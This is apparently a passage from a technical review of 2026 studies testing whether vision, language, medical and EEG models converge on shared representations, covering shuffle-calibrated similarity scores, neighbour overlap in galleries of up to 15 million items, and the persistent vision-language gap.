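In both of these studies, the models differed in several ways at once. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, trained 101 models themselves so that they could change one thing at a time. In their main experiment, they compared five training objectives, using the same 121,135 chest X-rays and the same starting weights, from the image encoder DINOv3, for each. They trained each model with three random seeds, then measured mutual kNN on 2,500 other X-rays with k = 10, where the chance level is 0.004.

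| Objective | What the network learns to do | Same size, different seeds | Small and larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label supervision | Predict 13 medical findings | 0.062 | 0.057 |
| Masked image modelling | Fill in hidden parts of an image | 0.411 | 0.354 |
| Self-distillation | Match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself | 0.571 | 0.423 |
| Image-image contrastive | Match two altered versions of an image | 0.606 | 0.482 |
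| Image-report contrastive | Match an image with its written report | 0.653 | 0.497 |

The seed column is for the small models. Pairs of small models trained on labels and differing only in random seed shared fewer than one in ten neighbours, while pairs trained with the other objectives shared four to seven in ten. Label supervision also scored lowest when Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used a different training recipe, and for small models of tissue images. For larger models of tissue images the gap was much smaller, with labels at 0.360 and the other objectives between 0.371 and 0.468.

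The small label-trained models were the second most accurate at detecting findings in chest X-rays, while the image-image models were the least accurate despite being the second most alike. The label-trained models may be less alike because predicting 13 findings determines only the directions that separate those findings and leaves the rest of the arrangement to chance. The other objectives constrain how each image relates to many others, or require enough detail to reconstruct it. The researchers did not test this explanation in the trained models.

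Training on different patients made less difference than changing the seed, at least for image-image models. Two models with the same seed and no patients in common shared 0.780 of their neighbours, compared with 0.594 for two models with the same patients and different seeds.

The models' common starting point limits what we can conclude from these results about convergence. No small chest model shared more than 0.146 of its neighbours with the original DINOv3 weights, so the agreement is not simply left over from them. But the researchers also trained one model per objective from random weights, and overall these were not significantly closer to models with the same objective than to the others. The experiment shows that the objective affects how far models with a common origin drift apart, but not that models with different origins arrive at the same arrangement, as the Platonic Representation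 Hypothesis predicts. The researchers tested the effect only with mutual kNN and CKNNA, so it may not hold for global scores.

### What the medical models agree about

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also compared 18 public models on five kinds of medical image. The average mutual kNN on 2,500 images was 0.091 for chest X-rays and mammograms but 0.300 for tissue images. An untrained network shared 0.036 of its neighbours with the public models on chest X-rays, nine times the chance level, so some agreement arises without training.

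The number of images did not cause these differences. The researchers set k to 0.4% of each collection, which is 80 neighbours among 20,000 images and 10 among 2,500. At this share, using the full collections instead of 2,500 images changed the averages by at most 0.003. Raising k from 10 to 50 without adding images increased the overlap for every kind of image. As with the general vision models, the ranking of model pairs carried over from one kind of image to another better than the scores did, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.90.

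For chest X-rays, the researchers examined which images the models agreed on. The hospital collection an image came from explained 48% of the variation in agreement, the direction of the X-ray beam 36%, and the medical findings only 10%. These shares overlap because hospitals differ in their patients and equipment.

Agreement was highest, at 0.334, for a collection of children's X-rays, which supplied only 38 of the 2,500 images. Two models that grouped these X-rays together, but in random order, would already share 10/37, or 0.27, of their neighbours. In the largest collection, with 971 images, the same calculation gives 0.01, and the models shared 0.071. The lower score therefore reflects more agreement about detail. Adding a small group of distinctive images to a dataset can raise the average score without any change in the models.

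Comparing the X-rays with their written reports gave a mutual kNN of 0.013, about three times the chance level. Huh and colleagues found 0.16 for Wikipedia images and captions, which is 16 times the chance level in their study. Part of the gap may arise because Huh and colleagues searched for the best pair of layers and this study did not. Chest X-rays also look much more alike than Wikipedia images do, so choosing the nearest ones depends on finer distinctions.

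The models' similarity scores did not match a radiologist's judgement either. For each of 300 sets of three X-rays, the radiologist chose which of two was clinically more similar to the third. The public models made the same choice 43% to 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A second radiologist agreed with the first on 73 of 100 sets, so the task was difficult but not arbitrary.

As with model stitching, two models can share fewer than one in ten neighbours and still contain nearly the same information about the medical findings. The researchers fitted a linear map between two models' vectors on 4,096 unlabelled X-rays, then applied classifiers built for one model to the other. On average, the classifiers kept 98.7% of their original score, on a measure where guessing gets 0.5. A classifier that scored 0.76 would fall to about 0.75.

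## Calibrating scores against shuffled pairings, 2026

Raw values of different similarity scores are hard to compare because their chance levels differ. With 2,048 items, for example, two sets of random data as wide as the layers of a large language model can have a linear CKA of 0.65 but share only 0.5% of their ten nearest neighbours. Gröger and colleagues proposed a correction for any score with a known maximum. They shuffle which items are paired, compute the score again, and use the results to set the zero point. When they applied this to the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, much of the rise in global scores with model capability disappeared, but the rise in local scores remained.

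Maria Brbić of EPFL, a Swiss university, says in the university's news article *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that she and her colleagues started by asking why two random models that have never seen any data should score above zero. The article points to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where unrelated points are almost equally far apart, so any two wide random representations have nearly the same table of distances.

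### Wide layers and many layers

For random data with n items and width d, the chance level of linear CKA is about d/(n + d), so it rises with width. Width also inflates the score when two representations have something in common. Suppose each representation mixes a random part that both share with a random part of its own, and the shared part makes up a proportion ρ of the variance. With unlimited items, linear CKA would be ρ². Gröger and colleagues proved that with a fixed number of items, the measured value tends to 1 as the width grows, even if ρ is small.

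The method used earlier for unrelated data also gives the values in between, which are about (d + nρ²)/(d + n). If half the variance is shared, the true CKA is 0.25. With 1,024 items, the measured CKA would be 0.57 at a width of 768 and 0.85 at a width of 4,096.

Depth matters because researchers often report the highest score over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks offer more pairs to choose from. Let M be the number of layer pairs, μ the average score of an unrelated pair and σ a measure of how much such scores vary. The expected maximum is then at most

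μ + Cσ√(log M),

where C is a constant (3 is large enough). The probability that one particular pair exceeds μ by t is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), so the probability that any of the M pairs does is at most M times that. This becomes small once t is well above σ√(2 log M). The layer pairs don't have to be independent.

The second term grows slowly with the number of layer pairs because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. It is only a quarter larger for two 48-layer networks, which have 2,304 layer pairs, than for two 12-layer networks, which have 144. It also shrinks as the number of items rises, because σ falls.

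An interactive example on the project page of Gröger and colleagues gives unrelated data a CKA of 0.825 with 128 items, attributing 0.669 to width and 0.156 to the search. The 0.156 comes from the formula and greatly overstates the effect of the search. At that width, about 256, shuffled scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.004, so the best of a thousand independent pairs would be about 0.01 above the average.

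### From shuffled scores to a calibrated score

For a single pair of layers, the method has four steps.

1. Compute the score s with the items correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, so that images no longer go with their own captions, and compute the score again. Repeat this K times, usually between 200 and 500.
3. Sort the real score and the K shuffled scores together. The value 95% of the way up the list is the threshold τ.
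4. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(s_max − τ), where s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1. If s is below τ, the calibrated score is 0.

Shuffling the pairings removes the correspondence between the two representations but doesn't change how items are arranged within each one, so width, effective dimension and outliers stay the same. If the representations are unrelated, the calibrated score will be above 0 at most 5% of the time. The method also gives a p-value, which is the proportion of all K + 1 scores (K shuffled and one real) that are at least as high as the real one. With 500 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 1/501, or about 0.002.

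The division in step 4 keeps a perfect score at 1. Chen and Buja only subtracted the chance level from neighbour overlap, which lowered the highest possible score. In the example with half the variance shared, the threshold is about 0.43 at the smaller width and 0.80 at the larger one. With the division, the scores of 0.57 and 0.85 both become 0.25, the true value. Subtraction alone would give 0.14 and 0.05.

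Choosing the 99th percentile instead of the 95th raises the threshold and lowers the calibrated score. With 1,024 items this makes little difference, because the shuffled scores are close together. Gröger and colleagues found the same trends with the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles.

With few items, however, the threshold can be too high for a real relationship to pass. Two of the six items keep their nearest neighbour after the fold, but at least two do so in 24% or more of all possible pairings, so the calibrated overlap at k = 1 is 0. Calibrated linear CKA is also 0, because the raw value of 0.07 is below even the average shuffled value. Both scores are 0 even though B is an exact function of A. A calibrated score of 0 means that these items don't provide enough evidence of agreement, not that they provide evidence against it.

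### Shuffling all the layers together

When the reported score is a maximum over layers, the threshold must also be calculated from maxima over layers. In the following example, which uses illustrative numbers throughout, a researcher compares three layers of a language model with one layer of a vision model, using linear CKA and 19 shuffles. The table shows three of the shuffles.

| Pairing | First layer | Middle layer | Late layer | Maximum |
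|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Shuffle 3 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

With the correct pairing included, there are 20 maxima, and the threshold is the second largest. If no other shuffle exceeds 0.36, the threshold is 0.36 and the calibrated score is (0.52 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or 0.25.

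Using only the late layer's shuffled scores would ignore that the researcher picked that layer because it scored highest. About 5% of unrelated layer pairs exceed their own threshold by chance, so the best of a thousand independent pairs almost certainly would.

Each row also applies the same shuffle to every layer. Adjacent layers have similar representations, so the same shuffle tends to raise or lower their scores together. If the researcher shuffled each layer separately, the scores would vary independently. The highest of many independent scores tends to exceed the highest of many similar ones, so the threshold would be too strict.

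Suppose a smaller language model has a maximum raw CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20. Its calibrated score is also 0.25, so calibration removes the rise in raw CKA from 0.40 to 0.52. For mutual kNN with ten neighbours and 1,024 items, the threshold would be about 0.013 for both models, and calibration would change a rise from 0.10 to 0.16 into one from 0.09 to 0.15.

### Tests on artificial data

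Gröger and colleagues tested the method on unrelated random matrices with 128 to 4,096 items and widths from 128 to 2,048. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of width to items, while calibrated CKA stayed at 0, including for data with many extreme values. False positives stayed at or below 5%. When the researchers added a shared signal, the method detected it more often as the signal grew stronger. Calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA, which removes the same bias with a formula.

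One test of the search over layers used pairs of artificial networks whose layers were all independent random matrices. The maximum raw CKA was higher with 128 layers per network than with two, but the calibrated maximum stayed flat. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave a score that rose with depth.

In another test, two unrelated random networks received the same random inputs. Calibrated CKA again stayed at 0, but this may not hold for real inputs, since the untrained network tested on chest X-rays agreed with trained models more than chance predicts. That agreement depends on the correct pairing, so shuffling can't remove it, and researchers still need to compare against untrained networks.

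### The vision and language models again

Gröger and colleagues then calibrated the scores for their 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned images as Huh and colleagues. They included Procrustes distance, which is the gap that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, and converted it to a similarity. Because it is slow to compute, they calculated it only for the 48 pairs that involve DINOv2. The table gives each score's correlation with the language models' capability ranking.

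| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

After calibration, three of the four global scores still rise somewhat with capability, so the project page's description that the trend "largely flattens" is more accurate than saying it disappears. Neighbour-based scores barely change because their chance level depends on the number of neighbours, k, and the number of samples, n, which are the same for every model.

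The result for debiased CKA is puzzling, because its chance level is already 0. A formula from Shi and colleagues gives its shuffled values a standard deviation of only 0.0014 with 1,024 items, so calibration should hardly affect it. When they used the same estimator on 187 pairs of mostly the same models, the correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.36. They could not explain why this differed from the earlier result.

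All 204 pairs had global and local scores significantly above chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore describe a small but real global signal that remains after calibration. Its growth with capability mostly disappears.

With this many items, even a very low score can be above chance. An overlap of 0.02 would pass, although it means two models share only one neighbour in fifty. Even at 0.16, the highest overlap that Huh and colleagues mention, most neighbours differ, even though ten out of 1,024 items is a fairly broad neighbourhood.

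The researchers repeated the analysis with 1,024 videos and their descriptions. The video encoders were four sizes of VideoMAE, fine-tuned to recognise human actions. Calibrated Gaussian CKA did not rise with language-model capability. Mutual kNN rose clearly for the two larger encoders, but the smaller ones limited the overlap however good the language model was. Fine-tuning also increased the overlap. It teaches an encoder to tell apart actions that people have named, so part of the agreement with language may come from those labels.

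### The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis

From these results, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks with different objectives, data and modalities "are converging to shared local neighborhood relationships". The name refers to Aristotle's view that universals, such as what all horses have in common, exist in particular things, not in a separate realm as Plato held.

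The Aristotelian hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, because two networks can have the same neighbours without having the same distances, so evidence for it is compatible with both. The researchers report finding little evidence of global convergence in these models, but they don't rule it out elsewhere. EPFL makes the stronger claim that the findings suggest AI systems don't converge towards a single universal representation in the way many researchers had imagined.

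Gröger and colleagues also argue that the local claim is easier to test, because when a global score fails to show convergence, people can dismiss it as the wrong measure. But Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument leads them to a specific global prediction, that ideal learners would have a linear CKA of exactly 1. Real models score far below that, with or without calibration.

The contrast between local and global scores is disputed. You et al. applied the same calibration to the 204 pairs and found that one kind of global agreement does rise with capability.

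### The layer with the highest chance level

Shi and colleagues accept the calibration but argue that applying it to a maximum over layers can itself remove CKA's trend. CKA's chance level differs between layers because it depends on each layer's effective dimension. In the illustrative table, the late layer has the best real score, but the threshold comes from the first layer. Compared with its own shuffled scores, the late layer would score about 0.39 instead of 0.25. Mutual kNN avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every layer.

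The number of layer pairs hardly affected the threshold. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, the average shuffled maximum was only 0.00006 above the highest average for any single layer pair. With 1,024 items, searching over layers therefore matters mainly because the search may include a layer with a high chance level.

They then measured how linear CKA changes with size within four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over 17 vision models.

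| Family | Raw maximum | Calibrated maximum | Calibrated, middle layer | Calibrated, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA, 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA, 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Calibrating the maximum removed or reversed the trend with size in three of the four families, but calibrated CKA at a fixed depth rose with size in all four. In BLOOMZ, the best match was usually near the end of the language model, while the highest chance level was usually in the first two layers. When Shi and colleagues searched only the later half of the layers, the trend returned.

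The same restriction did not help with LLaMA, where both the best match and the highest chance level were in late layers. From the smallest to the largest model, the maximum CKA rose by 0.014 while the threshold rose by 0.033. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, contrary to the prediction of Gröger and colleagues. The rising chance level therefore seems enough to explain the rise in LLaMA's best score, which is what they concluded for the models as a whole.

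These trends rest on few models. Shi and colleagues tested only three sizes each of LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, too few for a significant result, and did not include the largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion parameters. When they combined 187 pairs from BLOOMZ, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, the correlation between CKA and the capability ranking fell from 0.50 to 0.40, much less than the fall from 0.86 to 0.45.

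Preparing the vectors differently changed the results even more. Huh and colleagues had cut extreme values before comparing models. Without that step, the trends for BLOOMZ's middle layer reversed after the average shuffled score was subtracted, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual kNN. Calibration can't show which preparation is right, so even the local trend depends partly on a choice made before any score is computed.

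### Items that cannot be shuffled freely

The guarantee of at most 5% false positives requires the items to be exchangeable, meaning no pairing is more likely than another if the representations are unrelated. Groups of similar items break this condition. In the earlier example of a thousand items, two representations that agreed only on ten equal clusters had an overlap of about 0.10 at k = 10. Ordinary shuffling gives about 0.01, so the representations appear to agree. Shuffling only within clusters gives about 0.10, which matches the observed overlap and correctly shows no agreement beyond the clusters. Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles for grouped data, but they require knowing the groups.

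Recordings over time need another kind of shuffle. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models of electroencephalography (EEG), the brain's electrical activity measured at the scalp, using recordings from six people watching three hours of the television series *The Big Bang Theory*. Both the brain activity and the programme change gradually, so a short stretch of either tends to resemble the stretches just before and after it. Two models can share neighbours simply because of this resemblance.

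Ordinary shuffling destroys the order in time, so it sets the threshold too low. Waehner and colleagues instead shifted one whole sequence relative to the other and moved the part that ran off the end back to the beginning. This kept adjacent stretches together but broke the match between the brain activity and the scene.

This baseline changed the result for one family of EEG models, FEMBA. Its raw neighbour overlap with the image encoder DINOv2 rose with model size, but the overlap after shifting rose about as fast. Nearly all pairs still scored above chance, though the margin did not grow with model size. The chance level of mutual kNN is therefore the same for all models only if items are exchangeable.

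The EEG results also don't fit the Aristotelian pattern well. Waehner and colleagues measured a model's capability by how accurately its vectors predict standard features of the EEG signal. More capable models agreed more with other families of EEG models on both CKA and mutual kNN. In comparisons with language models, CKA rose with capability more consistently than mutual kNN, the reverse of the result for images and captions. The researchers suggest that an EEG model's nearest neighbours mostly reflect simple sensory features, while weaker similarities in meaning are spread over the whole set. They did not test this explanation, and 14 models and one television series are not enough to settle which kind of agreement grows with capability.

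## Neighbour agreement from a thousand samples to fifteen million, 2026

Nearly all the evidence that vision and language models share neighbours comes from sets of about a thousand images. In April 2026, Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison, searching for each item's neighbours in sets, called galleries, of up to 15 million items. The overlap between an image encoder and a language model fell almost to zero when k, the number of neighbours compared, was fixed at 10, but stayed the same when k grew in proportion to the gallery.

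The first version of their paper ended by suggesting that models trained on different modalities may learn equally rich representations, "just not the same one". A later revision, which added the test with proportional k, concludes more cautiously that the modalities share coarse structure and that there is no evidence they converge to a single representation.

### Ten neighbours in a growing gallery

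One Wikipedia caption describes the rear of a 2004 Volvo S80 in Warwick. The language model OpenLLaMA placed it closest to a caption for a 1995 Holden station wagon in a gallery of 1,024 captions, and closest to a caption for the front of the same Volvo in a gallery of a million. An image encoder would probably match the photo to another car seen from behind. The front of the same Volvo and the rear of another car are both sensible matches, but neighbour overlap counts them as a disagreement. In the small gallery, two models could both match the Volvo to the Holden because there were few other cars.

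With k fixed at 10, the neighbourhood shrinks from 1% of the gallery at 1,024 items to 0.00007% at 15 million. Setting k to n/100 keeps it at 1%, or 150,000 neighbours in the largest gallery.

A larger gallery doesn't lower the overlap by itself. Suppose many items lie evenly along the line in the six-item example. After the fold, about half of an item's nearest neighbours in B come from its own side of zero, and those were also its neighbours in A. The overlap is therefore about 0.5 whether there are a thousand items or a billion. It falls as the gallery grows only if each representation also varies in ways the other doesn't.

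1. Let the items vary along s coordinates that A and B share, and along p private coordinates in each that are unrelated to anything in the other. All coordinates have a similar spread.
2. An item's k nearest neighbours in A lie within some distance r. The number of items within r is proportional to n × r^(s+p), so r^(s+p) is proportional to k/n.
3. These neighbours are already close to the item along the shared coordinates. To be neighbours in B as well, they must also happen to lie within about r along B's private coordinates. The probability of that is proportional to r^p.
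4. The overlap is therefore proportional to (k/n)^(p/(s+p)).

The overlap depends on k and the gallery size n only through their ratio, so at k = n/100 it stays constant as the gallery grows. At a fixed k, it falls as n to the power −p/(s+p), where s is the number of shared coordinates and p the number of private ones. The exponent ranges from 0 when no coordinates are private to −1, the same as for chance, when none are shared. If half the coordinates are private, a gallery a hundred times larger cuts the overlap to a tenth.

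Shi and colleagues measured this exponent in a preregistered experiment. At k = 10, the median overlap of 15 vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set of items grew. The last column below uses their median exponents to extrapolate to a gallery a thousand times larger.

| Pair of models | Exponent | Overlap left after 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Same language model, different seeds | −0.01 | 93% |
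| Two vision models | −0.21 | 23% |
| Vision and language model | −0.57 | 2% |
| Unrelated representations | −1.00 | 0.1% |

In the simple model, an exponent of −0.57 means that slightly more than half of the local dimensions are private to each modality. For two vision models, the private share is about a fifth. Real representations don't divide neatly into shared and private coordinates, so these shares are only rough estimates.

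### From 1,024 items to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions of the original study as queries and looked for their neighbours in larger and larger galleries. The largest were a million Wikipedia pairs and 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. They first removed near-identical images and repeated captions, because copies would be nearest neighbours in any model. The table shows the results for DINOv2 and the three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model.

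| | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Chance level, k = 10 | 0.0098 | 0.0000007 |
| Overlap, k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Chance level, k = 1 | 0.00098 | 0.00000007 |

The chance level also falls, but at k = 10 it accounts for at most 0.01 of the original score of 0.135, so removing it entirely would leave about 0.125.

The chance level also falls equally for every pair of models, and pairs within one modality kept most of their agreement. At k = 1, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes had an overlap of 0.59 to 0.62 at every gallery size up to a million, and two DINOv2 models had 0.35 to 0.45. Models from one family are an easy comparison, since they share a training method and much of their data. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, which are trained differently, agreed less, but no same-modality overlap fell by more than about half. The overlap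 between vision and language fell fifty-fold.

Koepke and colleagues tested other explanations for the fall in scores as the gallery grew. The scores still fell when they chose the best pair of layers again at each gallery size, and when they used larger models or models from other families. To check whether poor captions were the cause, they had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write new ones of nearly 500 words for the million Wikipedia images. This raised the scores, but they still fell as the gallery grew. The results were similar when they compared language models with a video encoder and an audio encoder, in galleries of up to 100,000 items.

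### Small scores far above chance

Agreement looks much stronger on the larger dataset when each score is divided by its chance level. An overlap of 0.135 on 1,024 items is about 14 times chance, while an overlap of 0.008 on 15 million items is about 12,000 times chance.

The higher ratio implies that some of the agreement is finer than a gallery of 1,024 items can reveal. If two representations agreed on only 14 equal clusters and were unrelated within them, their overlap would be about 14 times chance in any large gallery. To reach 12,000 times chance from clusters alone, they would have to agree on 12,000 clusters of about 1,250 items each.

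But the ratio rests on very few matches. With 1,024 queries and ten neighbours each, a score of 0.008 means about 80 shared neighbours out of 10,240. At k = 1, a score of 0.001 means a single matching query. When Koepke and colleagues looked at matches in the largest galleries, most were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. A handful of these can produce an enormous ratio to chance even if the representations agree on no other details. The ratio is good evidence that the two representations are related, but the overlap better shows how many close neighbours they share, which is fewer than one in a hundred.

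*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) also suggests that the usual scores mainly reflect coarse similarity. It replaced every caption in a set with a similar caption from another image. Human annotators judged most of the replacements wrong for their images, yet CKA and neighbour overlap kept most of their margin.

### Newer language models

Huh and colleagues had found that better language models share more neighbours with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested whether this trend continues, using the original 1,024 pairs and 55 language models. Nineteen came from the 2024 study and 36 were newer, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. All were open models with at most about 70 billion parameters.

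For each of six benchmarks, they used the 19 older models to fit a straight line that predicts a model's overlap with DINOv2 from its benchmark score, then applied the line to the newer models. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the group's average, and negative for worse predictions.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Older models | Newer models |
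|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| ARC Challenge | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logic | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

On the four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models scored higher than the older ones but showed no more overlap. On HellaSwag and Wikitext, the old trend partly continued, but this result is fragile. When the researchers separated models with only basic pretraining from those with further training, and added more models to each group, R² was negative for both groups on all six benchmarks.

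A negative R² shows that the old line fails, but it doesn't rule out that overlap still rises. The line for GSM8K also fit the older models poorly, so its failure on newer ones is not very surprising.

In November 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues replied in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend persists if the captions are good enough. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on 1,024 images from each of several collections. The table shows how strongly overlap at k = 10 correlated with MMLU scores.

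| Captions | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, cut to about 10% of their length | 0.59 | 0.005 |

The shortened DOCCI captions did almost as well as the full ones, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. Overlap did not correlate significantly with GSM8K scores, which agrees with the earlier result. Herbst and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning depends less on the kind of knowledge that images and text share.

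These results conflict less than they seem to. The 21 models include old, fairly weak models such as BLOOMZ, so a correlation could arise from the gap between weak and strong models even if overlap levels off among the strongest. The reply also used ten neighbours out of about a thousand, a setting in which both groups find agreement. In the gallery of a million Wikipedia pairs, Koepke and colleagues found that the trend disappeared at k = 10 and returned at k = n/100. Neither group reports the trend for detailed captions and a fixed k in a gallery that large.

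### Several captions for one image

Koepke and colleagues also relaxed the original test's one-to-one pairing, using a dataset called CycleReward. One part of it has 12 generated images for each caption, and another has 11 generated captions for each image. Overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions.

The way the score is calculated makes most of this fall inevitable. With 12 images per caption, each image has 11 others that share its caption, enough to fill all ten places on its list of neighbours. In the text model, those 12 images correspond to a single caption, which cannot be its own neighbour, so all ten places go to other captions. The two lists then have nothing in common, even if both models arrange the scenes in the same way.

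CKA hardly changed, staying between 0.63 and 0.66 as images were added and between 0.47 and 0.50 for captions. The first version of the paper presented the falling overlap as a further sign of weak alignment, but the revised version treats it as a limitation of the overlap score. The revised version also proposes a variant that stayed stable. It counts neighbours above a fixed similarity threshold, rather than a fixed number of neighbours, and merges items from the same source.

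### Ranking every pair of items

Koepke and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini described for neuroscience in 2008. Versions of RSA differ in the distance and the correlation they use. The version Koepke and colleagues used has three steps.

1. In each representation, calculate the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between every pair of different items.
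2. Rank all the distances in a single list, from shortest to longest.
3. Correlate the two lists of ranks.

RSA is 1 if both representations put all the distances in the same order. Neighbour ranks compare only distances from the same item, but RSA also compares distances between separate pairs, such as P to Q and T to U. It gives every pair equal weight, however far apart the items are. Like debiased CKA, it leaves out each item's comparison with itself and averages exactly 0 over all possible pairings of the items.

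For the six items, RSA with plain distances is 0.35. The pair P and U lowers it most, because it is the farthest apart of the fifteen pairs in A and among the three closest in B.

The researchers applied RSA and CKA to photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes and captions written by Gemini. They used the scores between pairs of vision models as a ceiling for the scores between vision and language models. Vision–language pairs reached 83% to 92% of that ceiling by CKA, but only 51% to 58% by RSA.

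The percentages depend on which vision models set the ceiling. RSA was about 0.95 between models of the same family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3. In one test, DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA scored 0.55, which is 58% of 0.95 but 67% of 0.82.

CKA comes closer to its ceiling because it gives most weight to the directions of greatest variance. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three largest principal components of each representation, RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75. Adding the remaining components lowered RSA to 0.55 but changed CKA by only 0.01. Pairs of models within one modality agreed on the smaller components, so these are not just noise.

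Three components are too few to preserve neighbour overlap. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions keep most of the overlap between vision and language, but that it falls sharply under much stronger compression.

Disagreement about fine detail can't explain most of the low RSA. The main ImageNet comparison used 15 images per class, so only about one pair in a thousand came from the same class. RSA over all pairs therefore mostly reflects how the models order distances between images of different things, such as a teapot and a beagle. Huh and colleagues thought these similarities might not matter. Within single classes, vision–language pairs reached 77% to 85% of the ceiling, a higher share than they reached overall. That might be because vision models agree less with each other within classes, which would lower the ceiling. Either way, the large galleries provide better evidence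 of disagreement about detail than RSA does.

### Longer captions and same-modality ceilings

A caption omits much of what an image shows, which could explain the gap between the modalities. Koepke and colleagues tested whether longer captions would close it, using captions from under 15 words to more than 1,000. Agreement between language and vision models rose with length at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the ceiling. Language models agreed closely with one another at every length.

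They conclude that the gap arises because both kinds of model represent the details consistently but organise them differently. However, missing information could also cause it. A long caption may mention the angle of a car, but the average of hundreds of token vectors may barely reflect it. Agreement between language models shows that they represent the text alike, but this could happen even if they all gave little weight to the details that strongly affect an image encoder's representations.

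The gap is smaller for neighbour overlap in small galleries. Herbst and colleagues found overlaps above 0.3 between vision models and text encoders on two collections of 1,024 images with good captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. The overlap between CLIP's image and text encoders was 0.32 on one collection and 0.29 on the other. CLIP is trained to place an image near its own caption, which doesn't require the two to have the same neighbours.

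### Whether training could close the gap

In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap comes from the data and will remain at any scale. In one of their examples, two photographs of city buildings have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their captions have a similarity of 0.44 because one mentions red buses and the other a spire at night. In another, the captions of two small birds on branches have a similarity of 0.97, while the photographs have a similarity of −0.06.

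The gap was measured as the typical difference between two models' cosine similarities for the same pairs of items. This difference was 3.3 times as large between DINOv3 and a text encoder as between two text encoders, but 10.9 times as large between DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder, although both process images. The measure depends on whether a model's cosines are generally high or low, so it is a poor way to separate differences between modalities from differences between models. The examples are more convincing. They show that a perfect match is impossible when captions leave things out, but not how close today's models are to the best possible match.

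In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a 109-million-parameter text encoder to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same image. JEPAs, or joint-embedding predictive architectures, learn by matching the vectors of related inputs. On the original 1,024 pairs, the encoder's overlap with DINOv2 was 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model over 600 times larger. An encoder of the same size trained to predict the next token of the same texts reached only 0.111. The captions therefore do not limit overlap to the level at which newer language models plateau.

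The new encoder had indirect help from images, because an image-captioning model wrote two of the three descriptions of each picture. In a smaller test, using a text-only paraphrase instead lowered the overlap from 0.107 to 0.060. The largest gallery had only 5,000 items, so the result doesn't show that the encoder shares more fine detail with DINOv2.

Balestriero and LeCun also prove that such encoders, trained separately on different modalities, learn the same representation up to a rotation. The proof assumes that the training pairs link the same states of the world in each modality, that the best solution is unique up to rotation, and that every image or text completely identifies its state. Real captions don't meet the last condition, and Balestriero and LeCun list such incomplete observations as a limitation.

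### What counts as convergence

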